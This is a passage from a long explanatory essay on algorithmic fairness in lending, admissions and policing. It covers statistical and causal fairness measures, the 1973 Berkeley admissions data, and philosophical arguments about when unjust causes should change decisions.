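| Fairness measure | What people deserve ($D$) | What people get ($G$) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same for everyone | $\hat{Y}$ |
| Equalised odds | $Y$ | $\hat{Y}$ |
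| Predictive parity | $\hat{Y}$ | $Y$ |

Equalised odds combines two conditions, one for applicants who would graduate and one for those who would not. Among those who would graduate, $D$ is 1, so $U$ is 0 for those the college admits and −1 for those it rejects. These losses are equally common in both groups exactly when the college admits the same share of each group's future graduates. The same reasoning gives the condition for applicants who would not graduate. If instead everyone deserves a place, there is no reason to separate future graduates from the rest, so the formula requires the college to admit the same share of all applicants in each group, which is statistical parity.

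Predictive parity looks odd in this table because it implies that people deserve whatever the model predicts. Heidari and colleagues defend the idea with the example of drunk driving. The law punishes all drunk drivers for the risk they take, even though only a few crash and luck decides which ones. This defence fails for many predictions. For example, an applicant whose predicted chance of graduating is low because of her postcode has not taken a risk.

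They connect predictive parity with Roemer's ranking instead of with Rawls, by treating "admitted" and "rejected" as the only two ranks. Roemer's own ranks are much finer. With a common cut-off of 1250, someone who scored higher than 85% of their group is admitted if they belong to B but not if they belong to A. People of equal rank therefore get different outcomes even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

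The formula also gives a new interpretation of the proofs that a bank or college cannot satisfy every fairness measure at once. A panel that asks for both equalised odds and predictive parity assumes that people are responsible for their true outcomes and also for their predictions. When outcomes and predictions differ, Heidari and colleagues think that usually at most one of these assumptions is right, so the panel loses little by giving up the measure that rests on the other.

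To show that a wrong choice can do harm, they trained models on data about 1,994 American communities. The models predicted violent crime from 101 features, such as family income and the number of police officers. Higher predictions meant less crime, and the disadvantaged group consisted of communities where most residents were not white. One method kept the sizes of over- and underestimates similar in the two groups, which is like equalised odds for numerical predictions. The other maximised the average welfare of whichever group was worse off. With the same limit on overall error, the method that equalised errors left the disadvantaged group with much lower welfare than the other method did.

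Heidari and colleagues made up the formulas for welfare, so the experiment proves less than it seems to. In communities whose true value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, making a prediction more favourable by 0.1 raises welfare by 0.35 if the community is mostly non-white and lowers it by 0.025 if it is mostly white. A method that maximises welfare will naturally do better on these formulas than one that ignores welfare. The result does show that groups with equal errors can still have very unequal welfare when the same error matters more to one group.

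### Two readings of equalised odds

Heidari and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses equalised odds assumes that people with the same true outcome are equally accountable for it. Yeom and Tschantz similarly connect equalised odds with the What You See Is What You Get worldview. Weerts and colleagues think the measure is defensible only if there is no measurement bias or unjust life's bias and the errors it equalises do similar harm.

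Binns suggests that a panel that blames structural discrimination could equalise false positive and false negative rates instead of using statistical parity. He makes a similar point about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In his view, equal false positive rates reflect an assumption of structural bias, while equal calibration reflects an assumption that the difference between the groups is harmless.

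A little algebra helps here. Let $t$ be the share of good borrowers that a bank approves and $f$ the share of bad ones. Under equalised odds both are the same in every group, so

$$\text{gap in approval rates} = (t - f) \times \text{gap in repayment rates}.$$

In the lending example near the beginning, this comes to $(0.9 - 0.2) \times 20 = 14$ points. Since $t - f$ is at most 1, equalised odds never makes the gap in decisions larger than the gap in outcomes. But it removes the gap in decisions only if the model is useless, with $t$ equal to $f$. A bank that uses equalised odds accepts that the group with more defaults will get fewer loans.

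Binns's argument about COMPAS still has merit. When one group reoffends more often, a calibrated tool will usually give high risk scores to a larger share of its members who would not reoffend. If injustice raised the group's rate, these people bear an extra burden because of it, although they did nothing wrong. Requiring equal false positive rates removes that burden.

However, who counts as having done nothing wrong depends on the court's data, which record arrests rather than crimes. Yeom and Tschantz refer to evidence that Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be arrested for the same crime. This distorts the labels, as the clerks' leniency did in Binns's lending case. Equalised odds does not remove the distortion, because it corrects for how a model distributes its mistakes and not for injustice in the outcomes themselves. Heidari and colleagues' reading is therefore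 the better one.

### When only part of the gap needs correcting

Most gaps probably have several causes, and two methods allow a decision maker to correct for some of them. Yeom and Tschantz use a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which is the share of the recorded gap that reflects a real difference. Their test limits the gap in decisions:

$$\text{gap in decisions} \le \alpha \times \text{gap in records}$$

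If $\alpha$ is 0, this is statistical parity. If it is 1, the decisions may differ as much as the records do.

Suppose the college's records count applicants as qualified if they score at least 1250. In group A, 10.6% do, compared with 22.7% in group B, a gap of 12.1 percentage points. If half of the gap is real, the admission rates may differ by up to 6.05 percentage points. A 50-point score credit leaves the rates 6.2 percentage points apart, so it narrowly fails the test. This happens because removing half of the difference in average scores doesn't remove exactly half of the difference in the share of applicants who reach a cut-off.

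Yeom and Tschantz also calculated what happens if the decision maker picks the wrong number. If the recorded gap is entirely real but the college sets $\alpha$ to 0, it can judge at most

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times (1 - 0) \times 0.121 \approx 94\%$$

of applicants correctly. The 100-point credit reaches this limit. It admits about 60 unqualified people from A and rejects about 60 qualified people from B, which is 6% of each group. In the opposite case, where none of the gap is real but the college sets $\alpha$ to 1, it may admit group B more than twice as often as an equally qualified group A.

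Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, adjust the scores themselves. They first find the distribution that lies closest to those of all the groups, in the sense that moving everyone's scores to it requires the smallest average squared change. For the college it is a bell curve with an average of 1050. A number $\theta$ then determines how far each group moves towards it:

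$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + 50\theta \text{ for group A}, \qquad \text{old score} - 50\theta \text{ for group B}$$

A $\theta$ of 0 changes nothing, while a $\theta$ of 1 gives the groups the same distribution, as a credit of 100 points does. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the college admits 135 people from A and 197 from B. Zehlike and colleagues point out that a decision maker can choose $\theta$ to meet the American rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. Without adjustment, group A's rate is 47% of group B's. A $\theta$ of slightly over 0.7 raises it to 80%, with about 148 places for A and 185 for B.

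Moving both groups' scores to a middle level changes each score less than raising group A's to group B's level would. But if the college has no fixed number of places and keeps its cut-off at 1250, this method admits only 159 people from each group, while raising group A's scores alone would admit 227 from each. A high $\theta$ also lowers the scores of a usually disadvantaged group when it happens to do better than the others. The method works badly for small groups, and neither $\alpha$ nor $\theta$ allows for the possibility Binns mentions, that the lower-scoring group is actually the abler one.

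$\alpha$ measures only how accurate the records are, not what share of a gap comes from choice or from injustice. If underfunded schools lowered group A's abilities and the test measured those abilities correctly, $\alpha$ would be 1, however unjust the funding was. A decision maker can use $\theta$ to remove any difference that seems unfair, but the method does not determine how large $\theta$ should be.

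Yeom and Tschantz leave the choice of $\alpha$ to social research and public dialogue. As the case of Larry and Lisa showed, researchers often cannot divide a gap into a part due to choice and a part due to structure, but they can sometimes estimate what would happen if one condition changed. If equal school funding would raise group A's average by 50 points, a college that considers the present funding unjust has a reason to credit group A with 50 points instead of 100, but it would need a separate reason to correct for the other 50.

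## Marking causes as fair or unfair in a causal model

A college that wants to correct only part of a gap has to decide which part. A *causal diagram* separates the routes by which group membership could affect a decision. It consists of labels joined by arrows, and an arrow from one label to another means that changing the first would change the second. If an admissions officer prefers men, for example, there is a *direct path*, an arrow from an applicant's sex to the decision. If women apply to different departments from men, and some departments reject more people, there is also an *indirect path*, from sex to department to the decision.

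The designer of a model can mark each path as acceptable or unacceptable and then remove only the effects of the unacceptable ones. Two people can draw the same causal arrows and still disagree about how to mark the path through department. Someone who thinks that women freely chose where to apply, and are responsible for the result, will mark it as acceptable, while someone who thinks that unjust pressure influenced their choices will probably mark it as unacceptable.

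### Berkeley in 1973

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. According to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and the university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the departments separately in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), and the gap largely disappeared. These are the figures for the six largest departments:

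| Department | Men who applied | Women who applied | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

Together these departments admitted about 45% of the men and 30% of the women. Yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men, and in the other two, the men's rate was only three or four percentage points higher. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*. Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants.

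One way to remove the effect of department is to give each department the same weight for both sexes. University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* weights each by its total number of applicants and gets 39% for men and 43% for women. A fuller calculation combines each sex's applications with each sex's admission rates:

| | At men's admission rates | At women's admission rates |
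|---|---|---|
| Applying where men applied | 44.5% | 51.5% |
| Applying where women applied | 30.3% | 30.3% |

The difference between the rows is the effect of the path through department, and the difference between the columns is the effect of the direct path. Among people who applied where women did, the direct path makes no difference on average. Among people who applied where men did, it favours women by seven points, mainly because so many men applied to department A, which admitted 82% of its few female applicants. The size of the direct effect therefore depends on which group's choice of departments is used, but neither figure shows a bias against women.

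Both versions assume that nothing else distorts the comparison within departments, but the published figures don't show how strong the applicants were. Suppose a department admits 80% of strong men but only 60% of strong women, and 40% of weaker men but only 20% of weaker women. If a quarter of the men and three quarters of the women are strong, it admits half of each sex, even though every woman has a worse chance than an equally strong man. The women who apply could be stronger on average if only the most confident women dared to apply.

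Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell concluded that the admissions committees seemed fair on the whole, but they thought women's "socialization and education" had already pushed them towards subjects that were more crowded and less well funded, and that often led to worse jobs. Mathematics was probably part of the reason. A survey of Berkeley students in 1972 found that 44% of the men and 21% of the women were majoring in subjects that depend on it. Bickel and his colleagues therefore gave a structural explanation for women's choice of departments, though people often cite their figures to show that women simply chose departments that were harder to get into.

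### Explained gaps and resolving variables

Before causal diagrams became common in this field, the computer scientists Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders proposed dividing a gap into an "explainable" part and a remainder, and removing only the remainder. The corresponding fairness measure, which Tang and colleagues call conditional demographic parity, requires equal rates among people who share some accepted feature $E$, such as the department they applied to:

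$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, E=e) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, E=e) \quad \text{for every } e$$

To calculate the explainable part, they assumed that men and women in the same department should have the same admission rate, halfway between the two actual rates. At Berkeley, the explainable part is a gap of 17.7 points in men's favour. The actual gap in the six departments was 14.2 points, which leaves an unexplained 3.5 points in women's favour. On this measure, the main thing to correct is department A's higher admission rate for women.

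Department, like working hours in the childcare example, explains the gap only statistically. Whether it also justifies the gap depends on why the designer accepted the feature.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, made that decision explicit. They call a feature a *resolving variable* if group membership influences it in a way the designer accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if any causal path leads to it from group membership without passing through a resolving variable. If department is resolving, only the direct path at Berkeley can be discriminatory. If nothing is resolving, the path through department counts as well, and ruling out unresolved discrimination becomes a causal version of statistical parity. If only the true outcome is resolving, the rule becomes a causal version of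 equalised odds, which fits Heidari and colleagues' view that equalised odds holds people accountable for their outcomes.

Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every path is suspect until someone justifies it. From what they call the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a *proxy*, a feature such as a name that stands in for sex or race and should not affect the decision. The starting point matters most when nobody knows why people chose as they did. Until someone showed whether women's choices were free, a sceptic would object to the Berkeley gap and a benevolent designer would accept it.

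Deleting a proxy may not remove its influence. Suppose interviewers rate applicants with foreign names five points lower. A model that uses the interview rating but not the name will repeat the penalty. Kilbertus and colleagues would let the model use the name to cancel the penalty. If the name changes the rating by $\beta$ and the model gives the rating a weight of $\lambda$, the name gets a weight of $-\lambda\beta$, which here has the same effect as adding the five points back to the rating. Any other effect of ethnic background on the rating remains.

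They also proved that no measure computed only from groups, features, outcomes and predictions can reliably detect unresolved discrimination, even after the designer has chosen the resolving variables. Different causal processes can produce the same data, so the same model may show unresolved discrimination under one causal diagram but not under another.

### Changing the group, along all paths or some

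Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, asked whether a particular person would have received the same decision as a member of another group. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that

$$P(\hat{Y}_a = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_b = y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible prediction $y$. Here $x$ is the record of a person who belongs to group $a$, and $\hat{Y}_a$ is the prediction for that person as a member of $a$. To find $\hat{Y}_b$, one changes the person's group to $b$ together with everything that follows from it, and leaves alone the background facts that group membership does not influence. Changing the entry for sex on a form is not enough, because a woman who had been born a man might also have applied to a different department.

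Their example of a car insurer shows how the calculation works. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race like red cars more for reasons unrelated to how they drive. Suppose the insurer scores this preference, and belonging to that race adds 2 points. If a member scores 5, the insurer infers that 3 points come from aggression. When it changes the driver's race in the model, the score falls to 3. A premium based on the raw score would therefore change, while one based on aggression would stay the same, which makes it counterfactually fair. In a linear model, an ordinary regression that includes race makes this correction automatically, so an insurer that leaves race out introduces avoidable unfairness.

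The simplest way to meet the requirement is to use only facts that group membership does not influence. This rules out using the department an applicant chose at Berkeley. It can even rule out a perfect prediction of loan repayment, if members of one group default more often because prejudiced employers will not hire them. In the earlier college example, suppose belonging to group A causes the whole 100-point difference in average scores. An applicant from A with 1200 points would then have scored 1300 as a member of B. The college therefore has to give the same 100-point credit as under Roemer's ranking, which also attributes no part of a group difference to choice.

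Chiappa and Gillam thought this went too far, and in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) proposed changing the person's group only along the unacceptable paths. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out that the result is ordinary counterfactual fairness if the designer marks every path as unacceptable.

An invented hiring model shows how much a mark can be worth. The model gives an applicant two points for each year of experience and four for each past promotion, and each year of experience brings half a promotion on average. Unjust conditions cost women three years of experience. The unfair effect on a woman's score is

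$$3 \times (2 + 0.5 \times 4) = 12 \text{ points},$$

which Chiappa and Gillam's method adds back. Now suppose women also have one promotion fewer than men with the same experience, because fewer of them apply for promotion. If the designer marks this as a free choice, the correction stays at 12 points. If the designer blames managers who discourage women from applying, it rises to 16.

The method adjusts each woman's record instead of discarding it. Chiappa and Gillam contrast this with an earlier method by Nabi and Shpitser, which averages over the affected features. Under Nabi and Shpitser's method, a woman with fifteen years of experience could lose her advantage over one with five.

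### Was the choice of department free?

Chiappa and Gillam wrote that the effect of gender through department choice at Berkeley "is not unfair", and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, repeated the judgement. Chiappa and Isaac (2019) were more careful in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, writing that the path could be fair with respect to the college's responsibility but unfair with respect to society's if historical or cultural pressure had discouraged women from some departments.

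Whether the path through department is marked acceptable or unacceptable makes a large difference to admissions. If it is acceptable, correcting the direct path means admitting women at men's rates in the departments they applied to. Women would still get in only 30.3% of the time, so almost nothing would change overall. If the path is unacceptable, women should get in as often as men overall. With the total fixed at roughly 1,755 places across the six departments, about 155 would go to women instead of men.

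An applicant's choice of department can also reflect what the university did. Some departments may have treated women badly or advertised in ways that put them off. An applicant who avoided such a department made a choice, but the university would have a weak case for using that choice as an excuse.

The indirect path has two arrows, one from sex to department and one from department to decision, and discussion usually concerns only the first. Zeitler, in *Causality, AI and Ethics*, quotes Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell's comparison with a fishnet that has two sizes of mesh. All the fish are the same size, but the females try to swim through the small mesh and the males through the large one, so only males get through. The net treats every fish alike, but someone chose the mesh sizes, just as departments and administrators at Berkeley decided how many students each subject could take. Chiappa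 and Isaac note that the arrow from department to decision would be unfair if a college lowered admission rates in the departments that women preferred. Even if women's preferences were entirely free, they would not explain why those departments had so few places for their applicants.

Chiappa and Isaac also use the marks to choose a fairness measure. If every path from group to outcome is unacceptable, they recommend statistical parity. If every path is acceptable, equal calibration or equalised odds is suitable. If at least one path is unacceptable, neither equal calibration nor equalised odds is suitable, because a model that perfectly predicts an unfair outcome satisfies both.

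They apply this to COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, it rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Its defenders replied that it was calibrated. Chiappa and Isaac think both sides used the wrong test. Police patrol some neighbourhoods much more heavily than others, so race affects who has a record of reoffending through a path that Chiappa and Isaac consider unfair. This argument is stronger than the one about Berkeley, because heavier policing can give people different records for the same behaviour.

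### Whether sex can be separated from its effects

All the causal methods represent sex or race as one node in a diagram and its effects as other nodes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misrepresents what a social group is. Causal diagrams rely on *modularity*, the assumption that one can change any arrow without changing the others. To isolate the direct effect of sex at Berkeley, one imagines men and women applying to the same departments and assumes that sex would otherwise mean what it does now.

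Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with religion. Going to Sunday mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, so they are not effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, Catholicism would become something else, but a modular diagram implies that the rest of Catholicism would stay the same. They think that expectations about which subjects suit women are likewise part of what it means to be a woman in our society. If math stopped being what they call "a male-y thing", the social meaning of sex would change too.

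They also ask why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and unkind, but having attached earlobes makes no difference to the rest of a person's life. A person's sex does make a difference, and a causal diagram places those differences on the indirect paths. A designer who removes these paths to find the "pure" effect of sex therefore also removes what made that effect so objectionable.

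If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, a university cannot excuse the Berkeley gap merely by treating department and sex as separate variables in a causal model. But they do not claim that every decision that depends on department is discriminatory. To identify which ones are, we would still need a moral theory of which treatment is wrong.

Judea Pearl, who did most to develop causal diagrams, answered earlier critics of modularity that we can reason about a change without being able to carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the difficulty remains even when we only reason about the change. If we take a hydrogen atom away from a water molecule, what remains is no longer water, and we cannot assume it will behave like water.

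Kilbertus and colleagues suggest the more modest approach of studying proxies that a researcher can change. For example, a researcher can send employers the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name. This avoids much of the problem, since changing the name on a CV does not change what sex means in society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still object to the usual interpretation of such experiments, because employers respond to everything they associate with women and not to a physical trait alone. The experiment can nevertheless show that an employer treats the two names differently, though it cannot show why fewer women applied.

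In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) take the objection seriously and change the counterfactual. They imagine a world without the injustice instead of a person of another race.

The objection barely weakens the comparison of men and women within each department, which only requires counting. It is a stronger objection to the figure of 51.5% for women applying in the same proportions as men, which assumes that department A would still have admitted 82% of its female applicants. If that many women had wanted to join department A, its staff might have thought differently about women, and the women who applied would have been a different group.

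### Who should mark the paths

In his thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus assigns the marking to modellers and stakeholders, who make "deliberate judgment calls". The stakeholders at Berkeley would have disagreed, because a department facing a complaint has an interest in marking applicants' choices as free and a rejected applicant has the opposite interest. So whoever runs the model should not decide alone. Courts already overrule such judgements sometimes. For example, the US Supreme Court rejected a power company's diploma requirement that excluded many Black workers and served no business need.

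How people mark a path also depends on their view of equal opportunity, so two people can agree about why women applied where they did and still mark the path through department differently. *Relative notions of fairness* distinguishes three such views. On a narrow view, an institution should treat people alike if they are alike now, so Berkeley could accept applicants' choices of department as they are. On a middle view, it should discount differences that come from past injustice, which would make the path through department suspect. On a broad view, society should let people of similar ability and ambition reach similar positions, so the schooling that steered women toward certain departments matters more than how the university marks the path.

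Better statistics can settle part of the dispute. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) introduced a statistical test for causal hypotheses about this case. Such a test can provide evidence against a claim about which arrows belong in the causal model, but it cannot determine whether a choice that sex influenced was free enough to excuse the result.

Choosing what to include in the diagram matters as much as marking the causes as fair or unfair. Tang and colleagues complained in 2026 that causal models of individuals omit conditions that everyone in a place shares, such as access to healthcare, and cannot easily represent how people and their neighbourhoods affect each other. The Berkeley diagram similarly includes each applicant's department but omits the university's decisions about each department's funding and number of places.

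## Whether an unjust cause is reason enough to change a decision

Suppose a bank and its critics agree that one group repays loans less often because unjust conditions left its members poorer, and that the bank's records are accurate. The bank's managers could still refuse to change anything, because they did not create the injustice and a failed loan costs them money whatever the reason. The critics need a principle that explains why the unjust origin of the gap should affect what the bank does now.

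Hertweck and colleagues considered a natural rule, that a decision-maker should use statistical parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has made their records differ. The rationale is that people are not responsible for errors in their files or the circumstances they grew up in, since they control neither, so neither should be a reason to deny them a loan. The rule makes parity right whenever these conditions hold, and only then. Hertweck and colleagues tested each half of the rule against an imaginary case with no measurement bias, and rejected both.

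### A treatment that one group needs more often

In the hypothetical case used against the first half, a severe disorder causes children great pain and shortens their lives. Every fetus has the same inborn risk, but the risk rises if the mother breathes polluted air. Job discrimination has kept mothers in the green group poor, so they are more likely than orange mothers to live near chemical factories. An expensive treatment before birth prevents the disorder but leaves the child with a migraine about once a month. A test perfectly identifies which fetuses need the treatment.

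The groups have equal potential but injustice has made them unequal, so the rule requires doctors to treat the same share of each. In a made-up example, each group has 1,000 pregnancies, and the disorder will affect 40 green children and 10 orange ones.

| | Green treated | Orange treated | Ill children untreated | Healthy children with migraines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
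| Treat fewer green | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Treat more orange | 40 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Meet in the middle | 25 | 25 | 15 | 15 |

Every way of reaching parity harms someone without helping anyone. Hertweck and colleagues stress that this point is more than a calculation of total benefit, which might justify sacrificing some people for others. When doctors follow the test, no child would be better off with a different decision, so there are no competing claims to weigh.

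An obvious objection is that the treatment is bad for most people, whereas nearly everyone who applies for a loan or a job wants one. Hertweck and colleagues reply that such goods can also do harm. A student may struggle at a university that is too demanding, and a prisoner who reoffends on parole returns to prison with a worse record. This reply is only partly convincing, because an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying a loan may reasonably want to take the risk, and when jobs are scarce, hiring one person means rejecting another. The treatment case shows that the rule has exceptions, but it leaves open whether parity is right for things people compete for.

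### Rescue drones

The counterexample to the other half of the rule is a flood in which a rescue service uses a model to decide where to send drones. Most orange people live in a crowded city and most green people in thinly populated suburbs, so a flight to the city saves more lives. The groups live apart because of mild preferences of the kind Schelling described, not because anyone forced them to, so the rule gives no reason for parity. Hertweck and colleagues still think fairness calls for parity, because everyone needs rescue equally and nobody deserves to drown for living in a suburb.

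Parity can greatly reduce the number of people rescued. Suppose that 1,000 people need rescue in the city and another 1,000 in the suburbs, and the rescue service has 120 flights. Each flight saves five people in the city or one in the suburbs.

| Flights to city | Flights to suburbs | Saved in city | Saved in suburbs | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| 100 | 20 | 500 | 20 | 520 |
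| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

With these numbers, full parity would mean 400 more deaths. Hertweck and colleagues do not ask for full parity, but they think a fair service would give up some rescues to narrow the gap. They admit that this example is less secure than the therapy example.

Parity between green and orange also seems a doubtful aim. If enough green people lived in the city, the service could equalise the two groups' chances by rescuing the green city residents first and leaving the whole suburb to drown. The suburban residents would have the same complaint as before. They are owed a fair chance as individuals, and the colour groups matter only because they happen to match where people live.

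### Making an earlier wrong worse

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020) that it counts against an action if it would compound an injustice that someone has already suffered. She does not ask for equal rates. In one of her examples, Amy's partner abuses her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely than other women to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices risk accurately will charge her more. Leaving her partner would not bring the price down, because women who leave are at particular risk of being killed. The insurer therefore adds a financial cost to the harm the abuse has already done to Amy.

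Hellman says people compound an injustice when they take it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting and so deepen or extend the harm. The insurer takes the abuse itself as its reason. An employer that rejects Aliyah for her poor skills takes an effect of injustice as its reason, because her school was unjustly underfunded. The employer is less responsible than the state, but it chose its hiring criteria against a background of unjust schooling, so Hellman thinks it bears some responsibility for the result.

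Changing the features used to judge applicants may not solve the problem. Suppose Darnell earns little because employers have discriminated against him for his race. A lender notices that judging applicants by income hurts many people like him, and switches to credit history, health and marital status. Hellman thinks the new features may compound the same injustice. That is plausible, since low pay also makes it harder to keep up with bills, and missed payments damage a person's credit history.

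Other reasons can outweigh an unjust cause. A hospital should not employ a surgeon who cannot operate, however unjust her training was. The principle therefore requires an employer to give the injustice some weight but does not determine how much. It is also hard to apply using only an applicant's file. Aliyah's test score looks the same as that of someone who had excellent teachers and ignored them. To tell them apart, an employer would have to ask about their childhoods, which is the kind of prying Anderson objected to.

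The earlier wrong may also not matter in itself. Imagine that Tom's skills are as poor as Aliyah's because he was ill as a child. If the employer rejects both, they are equally badly off. Anyone who thinks their claims are equally strong must believe that the strength of a claim depends on how badly off the person is, whatever the cause. Hellman could answer that only Aliyah's rejection involves the employer in somebody else's wrongdoing. But the principle would then be more about keeping the employer out of wrongdoing than about how much help each applicant needs.

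Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, prefers an objection that looks forward instead of back. When inequality follows lines such as race or sex, it does harm that the same amount of inequality would not do if it were spread at random:

- Employers learn to treat race as a sign of skill. Members of the disadvantaged group then have less reason to acquire skills, which confirms the stereotype.
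- People who live and socialise mainly within a poor group have fewer contacts who can help them, so one person's bad luck affects others.
- Stigma leads the rest of society to respond to the group's problems with less sympathy.

Accurate selection reproduces these patterns, so Eidelson's objection would apply even to an all-knowing employer who always picked the best candidates, if most of them were white men.

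Hellman and Eidelson disagree about some cases. If no injustice caused a gap between racial groups, selecting on it would compound no injustice, but it could still sustain a harmful pattern. Rejecting a man from a privileged group because of what childhood abuse did to him could compound an injustice without adding to any such pattern. Eidelson argues that his account is the more plausible moral theory and better explains the norms against discrimination. It is also more practical for a bank, which can measure a pattern across groups but rarely knows a borrower's history. His account makes the dispute about causes less important, because if the harm comes from patterned inequality, the bank has a reason to act even if the choice explanation is true.

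### Whether equal risk makes two applicants alike

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue in *Proceed with Caution* that a bank can apply the same rule to everyone and still fail to treat like cases alike. They describe a mortgage model that predicts repayment accurately. Applicant A is a single mother whose employment record has gaps because she could not find affordable, reliable childcare. B and C are a couple in a district that lenders once shut out because of its residents' race and that still has underfunded schools and a polluting highway. D has the same credit risk as the others but has suffered no comparable injustice, and the model treats all four alike.

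Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think it overlooks a morally relevant difference. Unjust conditions affect both A's recorded features and her real chance of repaying, so the model can predict well without information about those conditions. Even harmless-looking facts can reflect past injustice. Districts that lenders used to avoid now have more pavement and fewer trees, which makes them hotter, so a neighbourhood's average temperature might help to predict default. Leaving out race would not remove the effects of injustice from the data, and would make it harder for the bank's staff to see how far injustice had influenced the results.

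The bank also cannot just add a penalty for race to a penalty for sex. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach cite an example by the philosopher Katharine Jenkins. Even if women are less likely than men to have paid work, and Black people less likely still, Black women may have paid work more often than either white women or Black men. Their high employment rate would hide a disadvantage if economic pressure pushes them into jobs and employers consider them suitable for domestic service.

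However, the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment does not determine which similarities matter. If the purpose of the decision is to find people who will repay, A and D are alike. They differ in a relevant way only if the bank should also consider why someone is risky. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that the maxim needs support from a theory of justice, so it cannot by itself show that the bank must consider the cause of the risk.

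It also does not say what different treatment A should receive. Take the lender from the textbook example, which loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, and suppose A has a 70% chance of repaying. If a good loan earns 1 unit, lending to her brings in on average

$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 6 = -1.1 \text{ units}.$$

Somebody has to bear this loss, and A herself may suffer if she defaults. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach advise people who use such models to avoid quick conclusions, look for more information and think about which cases are really similar. This advice is more cautious than a demand to approve her.

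Wilfried Hinsch would keep these concerns out of the definition of discrimination. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), he argues that a model treats people equally if its predictions are equally reliable in every group, which is roughly equal calibration. He rejects equal error rates as a separate requirement. An airline passenger who knows he has no bomb can work out his risk of a false alarm from the error rate among innocent people. Security staff do not know he is innocent, and Hinsch thinks they may act on what they have reason to believe.

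Requiring a score to be equally reliable for every group can work against a disadvantaged group. In the United States, Black borrowers fall behind on payments more often than white borrowers with the same credit score. Making the score equally reliable would mean lowering Black borrowers' scores or raising white borrowers' scores, which would widen the gap between the two groups.

Hinsch thinks a just outcome requires more than equal reliability. Distributive justice also requires that the burden on each person be proportionate and that the results fit a just overall distribution. For example, a poor score for moving house often may do much more damage to someone with little money than to a well-paid professional. Hinsch could therefore agree with Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach that A has a complaint, but they would disagree about whether the model was unfair to her or was fair but used in an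 unjust society. On Hinsch's view, the remedy may be redistribution, with no change to the score.

### Evidence that depends on injustice

Loi and colleagues think existing accounts do not capture a difference between two ways of directing police patrols. The first uses past crime records to predict where crime will happen. The second uses cameras, spread evenly across a city, to find suspects after someone reports a violent crime. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where violent crime is more common partly because of past injustice, and both expose innocent residents there to more stops and searches. Hellman's principle therefore counts against both, yet many people would find the predictive system less fair.

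Loi and colleagues explain this by asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. Their test has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without it and ask whether the evidence would still indicate the outcome.
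4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

In the mechanism that Loi and colleagues describe for crime in a poor minority neighbourhood, discriminatory lending led to segregation, which led to disinvestment and underfunded schools. These left residents with few jobs, and concentrated poverty raised the crime rate. Several of these links are unjust. Without them, crime would probably be spread more evenly, and last year's crime records would be much less useful for predicting where it happens next. The records therefore fail a standard that rejects data whose predictive value depends on injustice.

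Crime records from a busy railway station pass the test, because crowds and distraction attract pickpockets in a just society too. So do records of several break-ins on one block over a few nights. The camera passes because it would film a robbery whatever the cause of the robber's poverty. The test therefore applies to a particular use of evidence, not to a whole type of data. Past arrests are suspect if they predict reoffending only because people return to the same unjust pressures, or because the police watch some groups more closely. A threat the defendant made during the crime would be informative even in a just society.

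The test gives less obvious results when doctors have to ration a drug. Loi and colleagues compare three reasons why the drug might help some patients less than others.

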